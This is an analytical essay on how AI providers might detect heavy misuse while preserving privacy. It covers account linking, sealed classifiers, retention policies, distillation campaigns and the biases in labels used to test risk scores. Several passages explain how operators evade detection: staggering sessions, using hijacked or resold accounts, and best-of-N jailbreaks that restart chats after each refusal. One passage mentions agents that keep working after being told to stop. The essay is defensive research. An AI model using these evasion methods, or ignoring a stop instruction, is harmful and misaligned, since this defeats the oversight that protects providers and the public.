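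The precision figures come from random samples that Facebook's security staff inspected. Cao and colleagues don't give the sample sizes, but at least one sample may have had only 14 accounts. Of the accounts reviewed for app installs, 28.6 per cent were fake, attackers had taken over 42.9 per cent with malware and 21.4 per cent by tricking the owners, and 7.1 per cent fell under "others". Four, six, three and one accounts out of 14 would give exactly these percentages. If the staff checked only 14 accounts and all were malicious, the true error rate could still be nearly a fifth. The staff could also look at what the accounts had posted, which a private AI service can't do. Cao and colleagues don't report recall, so we don't know how many groups SynchroTrap missed.

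A later Facebook system, described in *Deep Entity Classification* (Xu, Goossen and colleagues, 2021), classifies an account by what it is linked to. It ignores the account's direct features, such as its age, and uses deep features, such as the average age of its friends. An attacker can choose how many friend requests to send but can't easily change how many their friends send. The system follows links to friends, groups, devices, photos and network addresses, usually two steps out, and summarises what it finds in more than 20,000 measurements.

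Facebook trained the model in two stages. It first trained a neural network on about 30 million accounts that user reports and automatic rules had marked as abusive, along with a much larger number of presumed innocent ones. A check found that 90 to 95 per cent of these labels were correct. Facebook then trained a second model, which took the network's condensed output as input, on 240,000 accounts that people had reviewed.

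The researchers tested the two-stage model on accounts that had already passed Facebook's early checks. At 95 per cent precision, it found half of the abusive accounts. A model based on the accounts' own behaviour never reached that precision, which supports the idea that an account's surroundings can be more useful than its behaviour. But half of the accounts in this test were abusive, compared with about 5 per cent in normal use. With the same error rates, precision in normal use would drop to about 51 per cent.

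Precision stayed above 97 per cent in practice, so Facebook presumably used a stricter threshold. Xu and colleagues estimate that the system cut the share of abusive accounts from 5.2 to 3.8 per cent, which means it caught about 27 per cent of the abusive accounts that other systems had missed. This is a good result for Facebook, but heavy misusers are surely much rarer on an AI service.

The system also relies largely on friendships and groups, which an AI service doesn't have. An AI provider could still calculate the average age of the accounts on a device, or the share of failed payments among accounts at one address. Xu and colleagues saw no sign of attackers adapting during the month they measured, and Facebook had received no reports of it since launch. Attackers had sometimes adapted to earlier systems within hours. That resistance might not carry over to an AI service, because a Facebook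 spammer needs real people as friends, while a misuser who brings their own cards and servers controls everything linked to their accounts.

### How WhatsApp finds bulk senders

WhatsApp can't read the messages it carries, which makes it more like a private AI service. WhatsApp's *Stopping Abuse* (2019) says the company, which had 1.5 billion monthly users, was banning over two million accounts a month for bulk or automated messaging. More than 75 per cent of the banned accounts had no recent user report against them. Roughly 20 per cent of bans came at registration, before the account had sent anything.

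At registration, WhatsApp checks whether someone has recently abused a similar phone number and whether the computer network has a suspicious history. Once an account is active, WhatsApp looks mainly at speed. An account that tries to send 100 messages in 15 seconds, five minutes after registering, is almost certainly abusive, and WhatsApp bans it automatically. A new account that messages dozens of people who don't have its number in their contacts might be a spammer or someone announcing a new number, so WhatsApp also considers how suspicious the registration was. It also checks whether the "typing" notice appears before messages, because simple automation often fails to produce it.

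WhatsApp trains its models on past bans to predict whether a user is likely to be banned, which makes them a kind of risk score. But the white paper gives no recall or precision, and WhatsApp describes mistaken bans as rare without giving a figure. A model trained on past bans also learns any mistakes in those bans, unless appeals correct them.

WhatsApp prohibits bulk messaging whatever the messages contain, so evidence that an account is automated is also evidence that it broke the rules. Automation is normal on an AI service, so WhatsApp's registration checks are more useful there than its speed checks. A provider can use registration checks to see whether a new account resembles ones it has already banned, even if high volume is allowed.

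### Which abuse metadata suits

Pfefferkorn (2022), in *Content-Oblivious Trust and Safety Techniques*, surveyed people at online services about how they detect 12 kinds of abuse. The 13 respondents came from 11 organisations, including WhatsApp and Facebook Messenger. Nine said their service used metadata, meaning information about a message, file or user rather than what it contains. All nine used network addresses, account names and the frequency of actions. The survey also asked whether metadata, automatic scanning of content or reports from users was most useful for each kind of abuse:

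| Kind of abuse | Services using metadata for it (of 9) | Metadata most useful | Scanning most useful | User reports most useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bots and fake behaviour | 9 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Spam | 9 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Misinformation | 5 | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| Phishing and malware | 8 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Child sexual abuse images | 8 | 0 | 7 | 2 |
| Hate speech | 2 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Self-harm | 1 | 0 | 2 | 6 |

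Metadata did best where the abuse consists of coordinated or repeated activity. It did badly for self-harm and for images of child abuse, where a single message can be the whole offence. Metadata was not the outright winner for any kind of abuse overall, although among the nine services that scanned content it came first for bots, by only three votes to two.

The survey is small and records opinions about usefulness rather than measured accuracy, and Pfefferkorn warns that its results don't generalise to all services. Still, it helps explain why the precedents at Facebook and WhatsApp look encouraging, as they mostly concern spam and fake accounts. The survey category closest to the extortion group's work is phishing and malware, where four respondents preferred scanning and only one preferred metadata.

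AI providers also have far fewer user reports to work with. Someone who receives a spam message can report the sender, but a ransomware victim doesn't know which model helped write the program. Outside tips can fill part of this gap. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page says the company gets leads from intelligence partners and open sources as well as from its own detection tools and enforcement team.

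### Coordinated accounts at AI companies

Distillation is training one model on the answers of a stronger model. Companies routinely do this with their own models, but a competitor can use it to copy a model without permission. Distillation requires a very large number of answers, so it leads to coordinated bulk use. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes three campaigns against its model Claude by the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Together, the companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and generated over 16 million exchanges.

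Anthropic could read the prompts, so the case doesn't test content-free detection. Its description does allow a rough division between what came from metadata and what came from reading:

| Campaign | Exchanges | From metadata | From prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Synchronised traffic, shared payment methods and coordinated timing; request metadata that led to specific researchers | Requests to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, to grade work, and to rephrase politically sensitive questions |
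| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Hundreds of accounts of different types; request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff | Work on agents, coding, data analysis and images; later, attempts to reconstruct Claude's reasoning |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Infrastructure shared with the company; timing that fitted its public product plans; nearly half its traffic moved to a new Claude model within 24 hours | Coding and tool use by agents |

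The metadata mainly showed who ran the accounts and that they belonged together. That may have been enough to establish a violation here, because Anthropic doesn't offer commercial access to Claude in China and the accounts were fraudulent. It would not be enough to establish most other kinds of misuse. For example, an investigator could know that one company in a permitted country runs 300 accounts without knowing whether the company is using them to write malware.

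The prompts showed what the accounts were doing. One typical prompt was a request for Claude to act as an expert data analyst, which is harmless by itself. It became suspicious when variations arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts. A provider that couldn't read the prompts might still notice requests of similar length arriving at the same times, but a company analysing its own sales figures could produce the same pattern.

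Anthropic doesn't define "request metadata" or say which evidence came first. If repetitive prompts drew its attention and the payment records then led it to the other accounts, a provider without access to prompts might never have started looking. In some cases, other companies that had seen the same operators confirmed the attribution.

The averages in these campaigns show why linking accounts matters. The 24,000 accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* reports a later campaign that ran from 22 April to 5 June. Anthropic attributed it to operators affiliated with Alibaba and at first put it at 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 accounts. That is about 25 exchanges a day for the average account, no more than many people who use a chatbot at work. Some accounts must have been busier, but scoring each account by its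 own volume would probably have missed most of the accounts.

Other companies have had the same problem. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee in February 2026 that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and were systematically collecting its models' answers. Lawfare reports that Google made a similar complaint that month. Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that Anthropic had disrupted campaigns from seven China-based labs by September.

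Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that newer defences cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99 per cent. This figure doesn't measure how many accounts were found. In February, Anthropic had said it was developing ways to find coordinated accounts and to make Claude's answers less useful for distillation, so the reduction can't be credited to account linking alone.

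Investigating cyberattacks depends even more on reading prompts. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) describes operations by suspected state-sponsored groups and by criminals seeking money, and tries to measure how much Claude increased their capability. An investigator can hardly do that from payment records and request times. On a private service, the provider could still receive a partner's tip about a suspicious account, but could not check it against the prompts.

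### How operators avoid links

In the example with six accounts, the operator could avoid detection by starting B's sessions fifteen minutes after A's, and C's fifteen minutes after B's. No two sessions would then fall within the ten-minute window. The provider could widen the window to an hour, but that would create more accidental matches among the students.

Cao and colleagues argue that SynchroTrap limits the damage even if an attacker has unlimited accounts, because only a limited number of schedules can avoid overlapping too much. If the period contains *w* windows, they show that fewer than C(*w*, ⌊*w*/2⌋) accounts can use one address undetected, where C(*w*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* windows out of *w*. With their example values of one-hour windows and a one-week period, *w* is 168 and the limit is about 2 × 10⁴⁹ accounts, which is too high to constrain an attacker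 in practice. The true maximum is lower when the system tolerates less overlap, but they don't calculate it.

The economic argument is more convincing. An attacker who spreads activity over more addresses and more time pays more and earns less. Linking therefore probably works best against the misuse that needs the most volume. A distiller who needs ten million answers before a competitor's next release can't slow down much, while an extortion group that needs a few thousand requests over a month can do so easily.

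Operators can also use accounts that belonged to real people. In SynchroTrap's app-install sample, operators had gained the use of nearly two thirds of the accounts through malware or trickery. A hijacked account has its own card, device and history, so only its recent behaviour connects it to the operator's other accounts. *EVILCOHORT* (2015) describes a system that detects accounts controlled by a botnet (a network of hijacked computers), even if those accounts post nothing malicious. Its developers tested it on a webmail service and four social networks.

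Some operators buy accounts instead. *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts* (2024) found 38,253 social media accounts for sale on 11 marketplaces, for more than $64 million in total. These prices are a poor guide to the cost of an AI account, which has no followers to sell.

Resellers are a harder problem. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, 2026) describes a network of resellers that illegally supply China with access to leading American models. *80,000 relay servers help users in China* (Markovic, 2026) reports on relay servers that hide these users' identities. Anthropic found one such network running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replacing any that Anthropic banned. The network mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests.

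Linking may still work against a reseller, since somebody has to open, pay for and manage all those accounts. But the resulting cluster contains all of the reseller's customers. A provider that can't read prompts can't tell the distiller from a student who wanted cheap access, and a risk score for the cluster doesn't accurately describe either one. If the reseller has only one legitimate account, as a gateway to sealed hardware might, there are no other accounts to link it to.

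### Innocent people with the same address

Most network addresses that connected to Facebook had fewer than 100 users a day, but a few had more than 100,000. Some of the addresses behind the campaigns that SynchroTrap found were proxies or public access points, which innocent people also use. A provider that linked accounts by address alone would group these people with the attackers.

Timing helps less in practice than in the calculation with 2,000 people, because people who share an address often share a timetable. Students from the same lecture open a chatbot when it ends. Office employees log in at nine, and their coding tools may all start an automatic job at midnight. Unlike random coincidences, these matches don't disappear over a longer period. If E and F had also both started a session at 14:00, they would have scored 0.6, as high as two accounts under one operator, and they might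 match this way every week of term.

A provider can reduce such mistakes by requiring two independent kinds of link, such as a shared card and a shared schedule. This protects the students, who pay separately or use free accounts, but not the office with one company card. The provider could also ignore any address with thousands of users, but an operator who knew this would use a popular VPN or mobile phone network, whose addresses the provider would ignore.

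## Classifiers that read prompts in a sealed environment and report only an alert

The main alternative to content-free scoring is to have a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, read each prompt where the company's staff can't see it and send out only a short alert. Linking accounts helps a provider decide whose requests to count together, but a classifier can directly identify what the requests were for. The provider might then learn that an account has been planning a cyberattack without learning the name of the target.

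OpenAI and Meta have each built part of such a system. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing sends out alerts, but its announcement describes protection through encryption keys and limits on staff access and doesn't mention sealed hardware. Meta runs classifiers inside sealed hardware but doesn't let their results leave it. Anthropic first chose to store the text itself for 30 days, then moved closer to OpenAI's design.

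### A request passes through Private Safety Processing

Some misuse is hard to recognise one exchange at a time. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, in which somebody asks about a weakness in a company's software and, in a later conversation, about remote access or what security tools can detect. A system administrator might have a good reason to ask either question, but together they could be the start of a break-in. OpenAI also hopes to spot AI agents that keep working after the user has told them to stop, which is a fault in the model rather than misuse by the customer.

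Suppose an insurance company employee asks the model the first of those questions, and a classifier checks the exchange. According to Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a consultancy's account of OpenAI's setup guide, if the classifier refers the exchange for further review or a sampling policy selects it, the system encrypts the prompt and answer and writes them to the insurer's own cloud storage. The record expires after 30 days, and the insurer must not set its storage to delete it sooner. OpenAI keeps an index entry and a pointer to the record, but no copy.

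The insurer can also add its own encryption key, so that OpenAI's key alone can't open the record. Opening it presumably takes both keys, so the insurer could stop the review by withdrawing its own. In August, OpenAI was also developing a version in which it stores the records itself, encrypted with keys that the customer controls and OpenAI's staff don't have.

Two days later the employee asks the second question. If both exchanges are on file, software can examine them together and raise an alert. OpenAI receives a category and a severity, perhaps "cyber misuse, high", and uses them to decide whether to act against the account. The insurer receives the full alert and can investigate it in its own systems. If the employee was testing the insurer's defences, the insurer can appeal and may show OpenAI the conversation or the work order. If it chooses to show neither, OpenAI has to decide without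 seeing the conversation.

The initial selection limits what the later review can find. If the classifier flags neither question, the system can connect them only if it samples both. At an assumed sampling rate of 1 per cent, the chance of that is 1 in 10,000. An operation that sent 100 such requests would have a 26 per cent chance of having at least two sampled, and one that sent 1,000 would almost certainly have several sampled. Sampling is therefore much better at catching heavy misusers than someone who asks two careful questions.

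OpenAI lists coordination across accounts among the risks it wants to detect, but doesn't explain in its announcement how the system identifies related interactions. Each customer's records have their own storage and keys, which must make it harder to compare accounts that belong to different customers.

The design suits a large company that wants to catch a dishonest employee or a thief with a stolen password. It would also help the extortion group from the earlier example, which, as the customer, would receive full alerts about its own prompts, learn which phrasings the classifier catches, and control the storage that holds the evidence. OpenAI has some protection against this because it approves customers for ZDR individually and still receives an alert's category and severity when the customer doesn't act on it.

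DeepLearning.AI's *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* raises a different objection: a promise that employees can't see the data is weaker than a promise that the company's systems can't. Running the classifier in sealed hardware would largely answer that objection, because attestation would let a customer check that only the category and severity leave it.

OpenAI also reserves the right to move a customer to less private terms by making particular models ineligible for ZDR after written notice. Under Private Retention with Private Safety Processing, it keeps the customer's content in encrypted logs on its own infrastructure and excludes it from human review unless the law requires otherwise. Under Safety Retention, which OpenAI can impose to investigate or prevent severe risks, its staff may read the content that classifiers flag. A customer whose account raises serious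 alerts may therefore lose the privacy protection that made the alerts acceptable.

OpenAI began a phased rollout to API customers on 22 September, according to Convective. OpenAI's documentation now refers customers to the technical white paper the company had promised for that month. The system doesn't cover consumer ChatGPT plans, and Private Retention supports only three of the API's interfaces, excluding those for images, audio and bulk jobs.

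### Meta keeps the verdicts inside

In Incognito Chat, the model can refuse a request, and a separate classifier can trigger a refusal even if the model would have answered. Both run inside the sealed environment. The user gets an encrypted refusal, and Meta's ordinary systems never receive the prompt, the classifier's result or the refusal.

It is less clear which classifiers Meta uses. Christakis and Swire name Llama Guard 2, which checks prompts and answers for harmful content; Llama Code Shield, which looks for insecure code; and CyberSec Eval 2. They cite a Meta post about Llama 3, but report that the chat runs on a newer model, Muse Spark. CyberSec Eval 2 is also an unlikely candidate because it is a set of tests of how readily a model helps with cyberattacks, not a filter for live conversations.

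When Meta describes how a request travels through the platform, it mentions only that some models may classify their inputs. Its list of items registered in the public log includes "thresholds for integrity checks" and an "integrity database". Meta often uses "integrity" to mean enforcing its content rules, so these items may well belong to a safety filter. This evidence supports the general claim that moderation happens inside the sealed environment, but not the three names.

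Meta's software treats every request as new. It has no access to a database, and the phone sends the conversation so far with each message. Christakis and Swire describe another safeguard, a temporary block on users who repeatedly try to get around the safety measures, and argue that it can work entirely inside the sealed environment. It can within one conversation, because the software can count the refusals in the history it receives. But a new chat starts without that history, so the block ends unless the phone keeps its own count.

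This benefits someone who tries one forbidden request many times. In "best-of-N" jailbreaking, an attacker rewords a blocked request, sometimes hundreds of times, until one version gets through. If each version has an independent 1 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 300 succeeds is about 95 per cent. OpenAI's system could raise an alert long before the 300th attempt. The attacker can start a new chat after each refusal on Meta's system, where the main obstacles are the limit on credentials and the tedium of typing on a phone.

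Meta benefits from not holding the classifier's verdicts, because a hacker could steal them or a court could demand them. A verdict that someone has asked about suicide or drugs is sensitive even without the text. The refusals still protect people, including the user. A user can also report an exchange to Meta, which lets its staff read it, but a misuser has no reason to do that, and no other human is in the conversation to report it.

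Christakis and Swire expect police to object that a provider can't refer a threat it never learns about. They mention the Tumbler Ridge case of February 2026, in which OpenAI controversially failed to make a referral. They also think sealing the chats reduces Meta's legal exposure, because many claims against chatbot companies depend on what the company knew. Courts and regulators would then have to look at how Meta designed its classifiers and set their thresholds. But Meta keeps its models private, so most outsiders can't test how much the classifiers miss.

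### Anthropic's 30 days

In June 2026, Anthropic instead began requiring businesses that used Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to let it keep their conversations for 30 days, even if they already had a ZDR contract. Anthropic then deleted the data automatically unless its safety systems had flagged it or the law required Anthropic to keep it. Anthropic could keep flagged content for up to two years, and approved reviewers could read it through a logged process.

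Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that the most sophisticated misuse can involve many tasks spread over several sessions and accounts, so a system that checks each exchange and immediately discards it will miss the connection between them. It adds that some attackers use credentials stolen from legitimate businesses, and a provider can hardly detect this without knowing how the account normally behaves. A human reviewer also helps by confirming real misuse and clearing false alarms.

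In an August risk report that Axios quotes, Anthropic predicted that the rule would be unpopular and could seriously hurt its business, especially if competitors didn't adopt it too, but considered it essential for stopping attacks that span several requests. Anthropic probably believed in the rule if it was willing to lose customers over it, though that doesn't prove the rule was necessary.

Most of the customers Anthropic consulted accepted that data retention improves security, but many couldn't agree to it because strict rules govern who may see their files. They also have to notify clients and sign new contracts whenever another company stores such data. Many businesses declined to use Fable 5, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, and the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known reasoning benchmark, wouldn't run its verified tests on the model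 because that would have exposed its private questions.

The article also points out that attackers can steal stored data and courts can demand it. After the *New York Times* sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, for example, the company had to keep chat logs under a court order instead of deleting them as usual. OpenAI said that ZDR customers were unaffected because it had never kept their data. It is still unclear whether a court could reach logs in a customer's own storage through a suit against the AI company.

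Anthropic announced a replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on 1 September, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*. It lets customers hold the monitoring data themselves. Anthropic's automated systems examine a rolling window of traffic for signs of stolen credentials or of attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, and send any flags to the customer. The customer then has to staff the alert queue, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes. Anthropic doesn't say in its announcement what it will receive itself, so it's hard to tell how it would act against a customer that ignored the flags.

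Until the new system was ready, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with ZDR. For some months, it accepted a gap for those customers that it had considered too dangerous to leave open.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's plans now look much alike. CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), written before Anthropic's change, quotes the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia as saying that Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted to keep the alert and leave the case with the customer. Gogia also observes that no system can detect behaviour over time without retaining some memory. Meta's design has no such memory, so it can't detect a campaign.

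| Arrangement | Where the text is kept | Who can read flagged text | What the provider learns about an account |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, ZDR with Private Safety Processing | Customer's storage, for 30 days, if referred or sampled | Customer; OpenAI only if the customer shares it | Category and severity of alerts |
| Anthropic, 30-day rule | Anthropic's systems; up to two years if flagged | Approved Anthropic reviewers | The flagged text itself |
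| Anthropic, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with all options on | Customer's cloud account | Customer | Not described in the announcement |
| Meta, Incognito Chat | Not kept after the request | Nobody, unless the user reports it | No refusals or verdicts |

### What a content-free score can still add

A classifier that reads prompts has an advantage over a score built from request times and payment records, much as text improved the results on Hackforums. A provider with a good classifier might reasonably question whether it also needs a content-free score.

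The best reason to use a content-free score is that it helps the provider choose which accounts to read closely, since close reading is expensive and intrudes on privacy. With a uniform 1 per cent sample, the operation with 100 suspicious requests had a 26 per cent chance of having two or more stored. If the score moved that account into a group sampled at 10 per cent, the chance would rise to over 99.9 per cent. If that group produced a tenth of all traffic, the total sample would grow from 1 per cent to 1.9 per cent of exchanges. Sampling every account at 10 per cent would cost far more. However, the score would also select busy, legitimate companies because of how they pay or when they work, and the system would then store and review their exchanges more often.

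A score can also cover accounts that have no alerts yet. A classifier can't flag an account before its first prompt, but a sign-up check may already link a new account to a banned operator. The provider can then delay access or set a low usage limit before any harm is done, though this hardly helps against someone misusing AI for the first time.

Account linking could ease OpenAI's difficulty with related interactions. Suppose an operator has 200 accounts and each produces one low-severity alert in a month. No account looks worth investigating on its own, but a provider that knows the accounts share a device can add up their alerts without comparing the text in different customers' storage.

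The two methods can also check each other. Suppose one account in 10,000 belongs to a heavy misuser, and a certain alert occurs on half of those accounts and on one in 1,000 of the others. The alert is then 500 times as common among heavy misusers, so it raises the odds that an account belongs to one from about 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20. If the account also shares a card with a banned one, and such sharing is 20 times as common among heavy misusers, the odds rise to about even.

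This multiplication is valid only if the two signals go wrong for different reasons. A shared card and a malware alert probably do, but night-time scanning and a malware alert don't, because a penetration-testing firm produces both in the same job. Counting the firm's night-time scanning as well as its alerts would make the provider more confident without giving it much new evidence.

Disagreement between the score and the classifier can also be informative. If a cluster of accounts resembles several that the provider has banned but never triggers the classifier, whoever runs the accounts may have found a phrasing that gets past it. The provider can't read the prompts to find out, but it can run a second classifier on that cluster or ask the customer for an explanation. This check is much less useful if the provider has trained the score on past alerts, because the score will then tend to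 miss what the classifier misses.

A content-free score adds very little when the harm lies in one request. Someone might pay for an account for three years, use it twice a week for recipes and letters, and one evening ask how to make a virus spread more easily. The time and length of the request and the payment card would all be normal. The classifier may catch the question, though a fictional framing or a new jailbreak might get past it. The score is meant to find heavy misusers, not this person, but a provider that relied on scores alone would have no defence against some of the most serious requests.

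Neither method distinguishes the penetration-testing firm from the extortion group, since both would probably trigger the same alerts at the same severity. An appeal is more useful than an alert for telling them apart, because the firm can show its contracts and let OpenAI call its clients.

### When alerts become a profile

OpenAI describes its signal as narrowly defined, and a single alert does carry little information. With ten categories and three severity levels, for example, there would be 30 possible alerts, so each would carry about as much information as one letter of the alphabet. But the provider also knows the account and date for each alert, and it can collect many alerts.

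Suppose a law firm's account produces 40 alerts for computer intrusion over ten days in March and six for dangerous biology in June. Someone who saw only those alerts, and none of the prompts, could guess that a client was hacked in the spring and that the firm later took on a case about a laboratory. A journalist or a rival might be very interested in both guesses.

The list of alerts is still a content-based profile. It records what a named customer wrote about, when, and how serious a classifier rated it, and the provider uses it to decide how to treat that customer. It would hold little or nothing about most people, and the most about those who work with dangerous subjects, such as security researchers, toxicologists and crime novelists. There are good reasons to prefer alerts to stored conversations, since most accounts would have no alerts, the list contains no text, and a provider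 that enforces rules has to keep some record of who broke them.

How much the profile reveals depends partly on how specific the categories are. "Fraud against elderly bank customers" reveals much more than "fraud" does. As of early September, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had published the specific criteria its system would use to decide that something was unsafe, so customers couldn't judge how narrow the signal would be.

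How long the provider keeps the alerts also matters. OpenAI keeps its abuse monitoring logs, which may include classifier outputs, for up to 30 days by default. It can keep them longer if the law requires it or if doing so is reasonably necessary to protect its services or other people from harm. The second exception could easily apply to the accounts with the most alerts. Longer retention makes it harder for an attacker to avoid detection by waiting a month between steps, but it also leaves innocent customers with a record of old false alarms.

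A provider could reduce the problem by storing one number for each account instead of a history. It might give each alert a value from 1 to 3 for severity and halve that value every ten days, so a high-severity alert would count 3 at first, 0.75 after 20 days and less than 0.1 after 50. The total would show that an account had recently caused concern, but not whether the subject was computer intrusion or biology. The customer could still find the details in its own copy of the alerts. But if the provider added this number to a risk score, it could no longer call the score content-free.

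## Testing a risk score and setting its threshold

A provider has to check whether the accounts it scored highly later did what the score predicted. On Evolution, the market's sales records made this check possible. A private AI service has no such record, so the provider has to test the score against a substitute outcome, usually called a label. All the available labels are biased.

### Substitutes for the missing outcome

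Bans on the provider's ordinary service, where it can read the text, are the most plentiful labels. The provider would compute the score for those accounts using only content-free signals, check it against the bans, and then use it on private accounts. But a ban records what the provider found, which may differ from what the customer did. According to OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026), the company finds violations with classifiers, blocklists, user reports, human review and hash-matching, which compares the fingerprint of an upload with those of known illegal files. The test would count a customer who broke the rules but evaded all of these methods as innocent.

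Some bans also have nothing to do with serious harm. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists opening an account from an unsupported location as one reason for a ban. The score also uses network addresses and sign-up details, so a model trained on these bans could learn the location rule and look very accurate without finding any criminals. And if the provider bans an account on its fifth day, nobody learns whether it would have become a heavy misuser.

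Alerts from a sealed classifier have the advantage of coming from the private service itself, but testing a score against them only measures how well it predicts the classifier's output. Flagging the penetration-testing firm would count as a success, and flagging an operator who had found a phrasing the classifier misses would count as a false alarm. Meta's design exports no alerts, so they can't be used as labels there.

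Reports from victims, security companies or other AI providers can reveal misuse that the provider's own tools missed, but they are few and favour conspicuous campaigns. The cases that companies publish are even more selective. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 and chose as the most notable and novel, so they aren't typical. Only one, a distillation case, involved a Fable or Mythos class model. A score trained on these cases would rate accounts that use the strongest models as less risky, but those models might be rare in the cases because they were newer or better guarded.

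Police interest helped define the key actors on Hackforums, and AI companies both contact the police and are contacted by them. OpenAI referred over 200 cases of possible violence to the authorities between July and September 2026, according to Rijo's *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (2026). Because these referrals concerned violence, they would be a poor label for fraud or malware. They also depend on reading users' conversations. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) acknowledges that people also discuss violence in fictional, historical and political ways, and the company's staff review flagged conversations in context before referring anyone.

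A referral doesn't establish what happened either. Rijo describes a case in which OpenAI passed information to the FBI, and police then accused a Brazilian farmer of discussing plans to kill his son and attack officers. He was released with an electronic bracelet after 54 days in custody, while the court process was still open. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues that OpenAI handed over only his side of the conversation.

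Police and government agencies also ask for data about users. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI received 224 requests for non-content data, 75 for content and 10 emergency requests, and disclosed data on 307, 84 and 1 accounts respectively, according to its *Report on Government Requests for User Data*. In the first half of 2026, it received 620, 146 and 28 requests, according to its *Trust & transparency*. Such a request may concern a victim, a witness, or a suspect whose offence had nothing to do with AI. A label based on these requests would also miss nearly every misuser whom the police haven't noticed, because it would cover only a few hundred of OpenAI's users.

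### Outcomes known only where someone looked

Most of these labels have a flaw that statisticians call selective labels. The outcome is known only for cases that somebody chose to examine, and reviewers had reasons for examining some accounts and not others. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) describes the same problem in medical testing, policing, financial auditing and content moderation.

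Suppose a provider with a million accounts examines only the 10,000 busiest, finds 60 heavy misusers, and treats the other 990,000 accounts as innocent. If it then tests a ranking by volume alone, flagging the top 1 per cent catches all 60, a recall of 100 per cent. Recall is perfect only because the provider examined the same accounts that the ranking flags. If the quieter accounts include another 40 heavy misusers, true recall is 60 per cent, and if they include 540, it is 10 per cent. A better score that found some of these misusers would look worse in this test, because the provider would count them as false alarms.

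*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) shows that the error rate among examined cases may differ from the rate among all cases, however large the sample. If the provider recorded everything that influenced the choice to examine an account, it could in principle correct for this difference by giving more weight to the kinds of account that reviewers rarely picked. But it can't do this if a reviewer acted on a hunch or a partner's phone call that nobody recorded. The provider should therefore record why it opened each investigation.

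De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) argue in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that the standard corrections often fail even when full records leave no influence hidden. In the example above, reviewers never examined a quiet account, so the corrections have none to give extra weight to. The researchers suggest filling in some of the missing outcomes where experts consistently agree. For instance, if every reviewer would pass over a hospital's appointment system, the provider could label it harmless without an investigation.

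*Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) tested a version of this idea in simulations modelled on a child-maltreatment hotline, where the outcome is known only if a call screener decides to open a case. Hiding the outcomes of the other calls made every method that learned from outcomes perform worse. Combining known outcomes with consistent expert decisions worked best, except where that approach is expected to fail. Reviewers at an AI company could easily share a blind spot, such as trusting anyone who pays with a company card, and the method would then build it into the labels.

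Lenders face a similar problem because they never learn whether the applicants they refused would have repaid. One remedy, "reject inference", estimates those outcomes from accepted applicants with similar records. But *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) points out that the data alone cannot determine a model's average error when outcomes are missing in this way. A lender therefore has to make assumptions about the applicants it refused, as an AI provider does about the accounts it never examined.

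A random audit needs fewer assumptions. On its readable service, the provider could examine 3,000 of the 990,000 remaining accounts at random. If it found no heavy misusers, it could be 95 per cent confident that they make up less than about 1 in 1,000 of that group. But the group could still contain as many as 990 of them, in which case the volume ranking's recall would be only 6 per cent. Because heavy misusers are so rare, the audit would need a very large sample to give a useful estimate of recall.

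The audit may be more efficient if it concentrates on accounts that the score ranks highly but reviewers have never examined, as long as the provider records each account's chance of selection. *Hidden Tails* (2026), which studies how uncertain the worst losses remain when outcomes are observed selectively, proposes collecting further outcomes where they remove the most uncertainty for their cost. It also reports a range of possible risks instead of a single figure, which would suit a misuse score well.

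Some accounts will remain ambiguous after an investigation. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) addresses a similar problem in medicine, where treatment decisions kept doctors from observing whether some patients would recover. It uses ordinary accuracy measures for patients with known outcomes and compares predictions for the rest with experts' guesses. An AI provider could likewise publish separate results for confirmed cases and for accounts where its analysts could only guess.

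### Customers who choose privacy

Testing a score and setting its threshold get harder when the provider moves the score from a service whose prompts it can read to a private one. Customers' reasons for choosing a private service may be related to misuse. A provider that approves hospitals and banks one by one may have fewer heavy misusers among them than on its ordinary service. But privacy also attracts people who want to hide what they are doing, including operators the provider has already banned for something it read. If anyone can sign up, heavy misusers could be more common than on the ordinary service.

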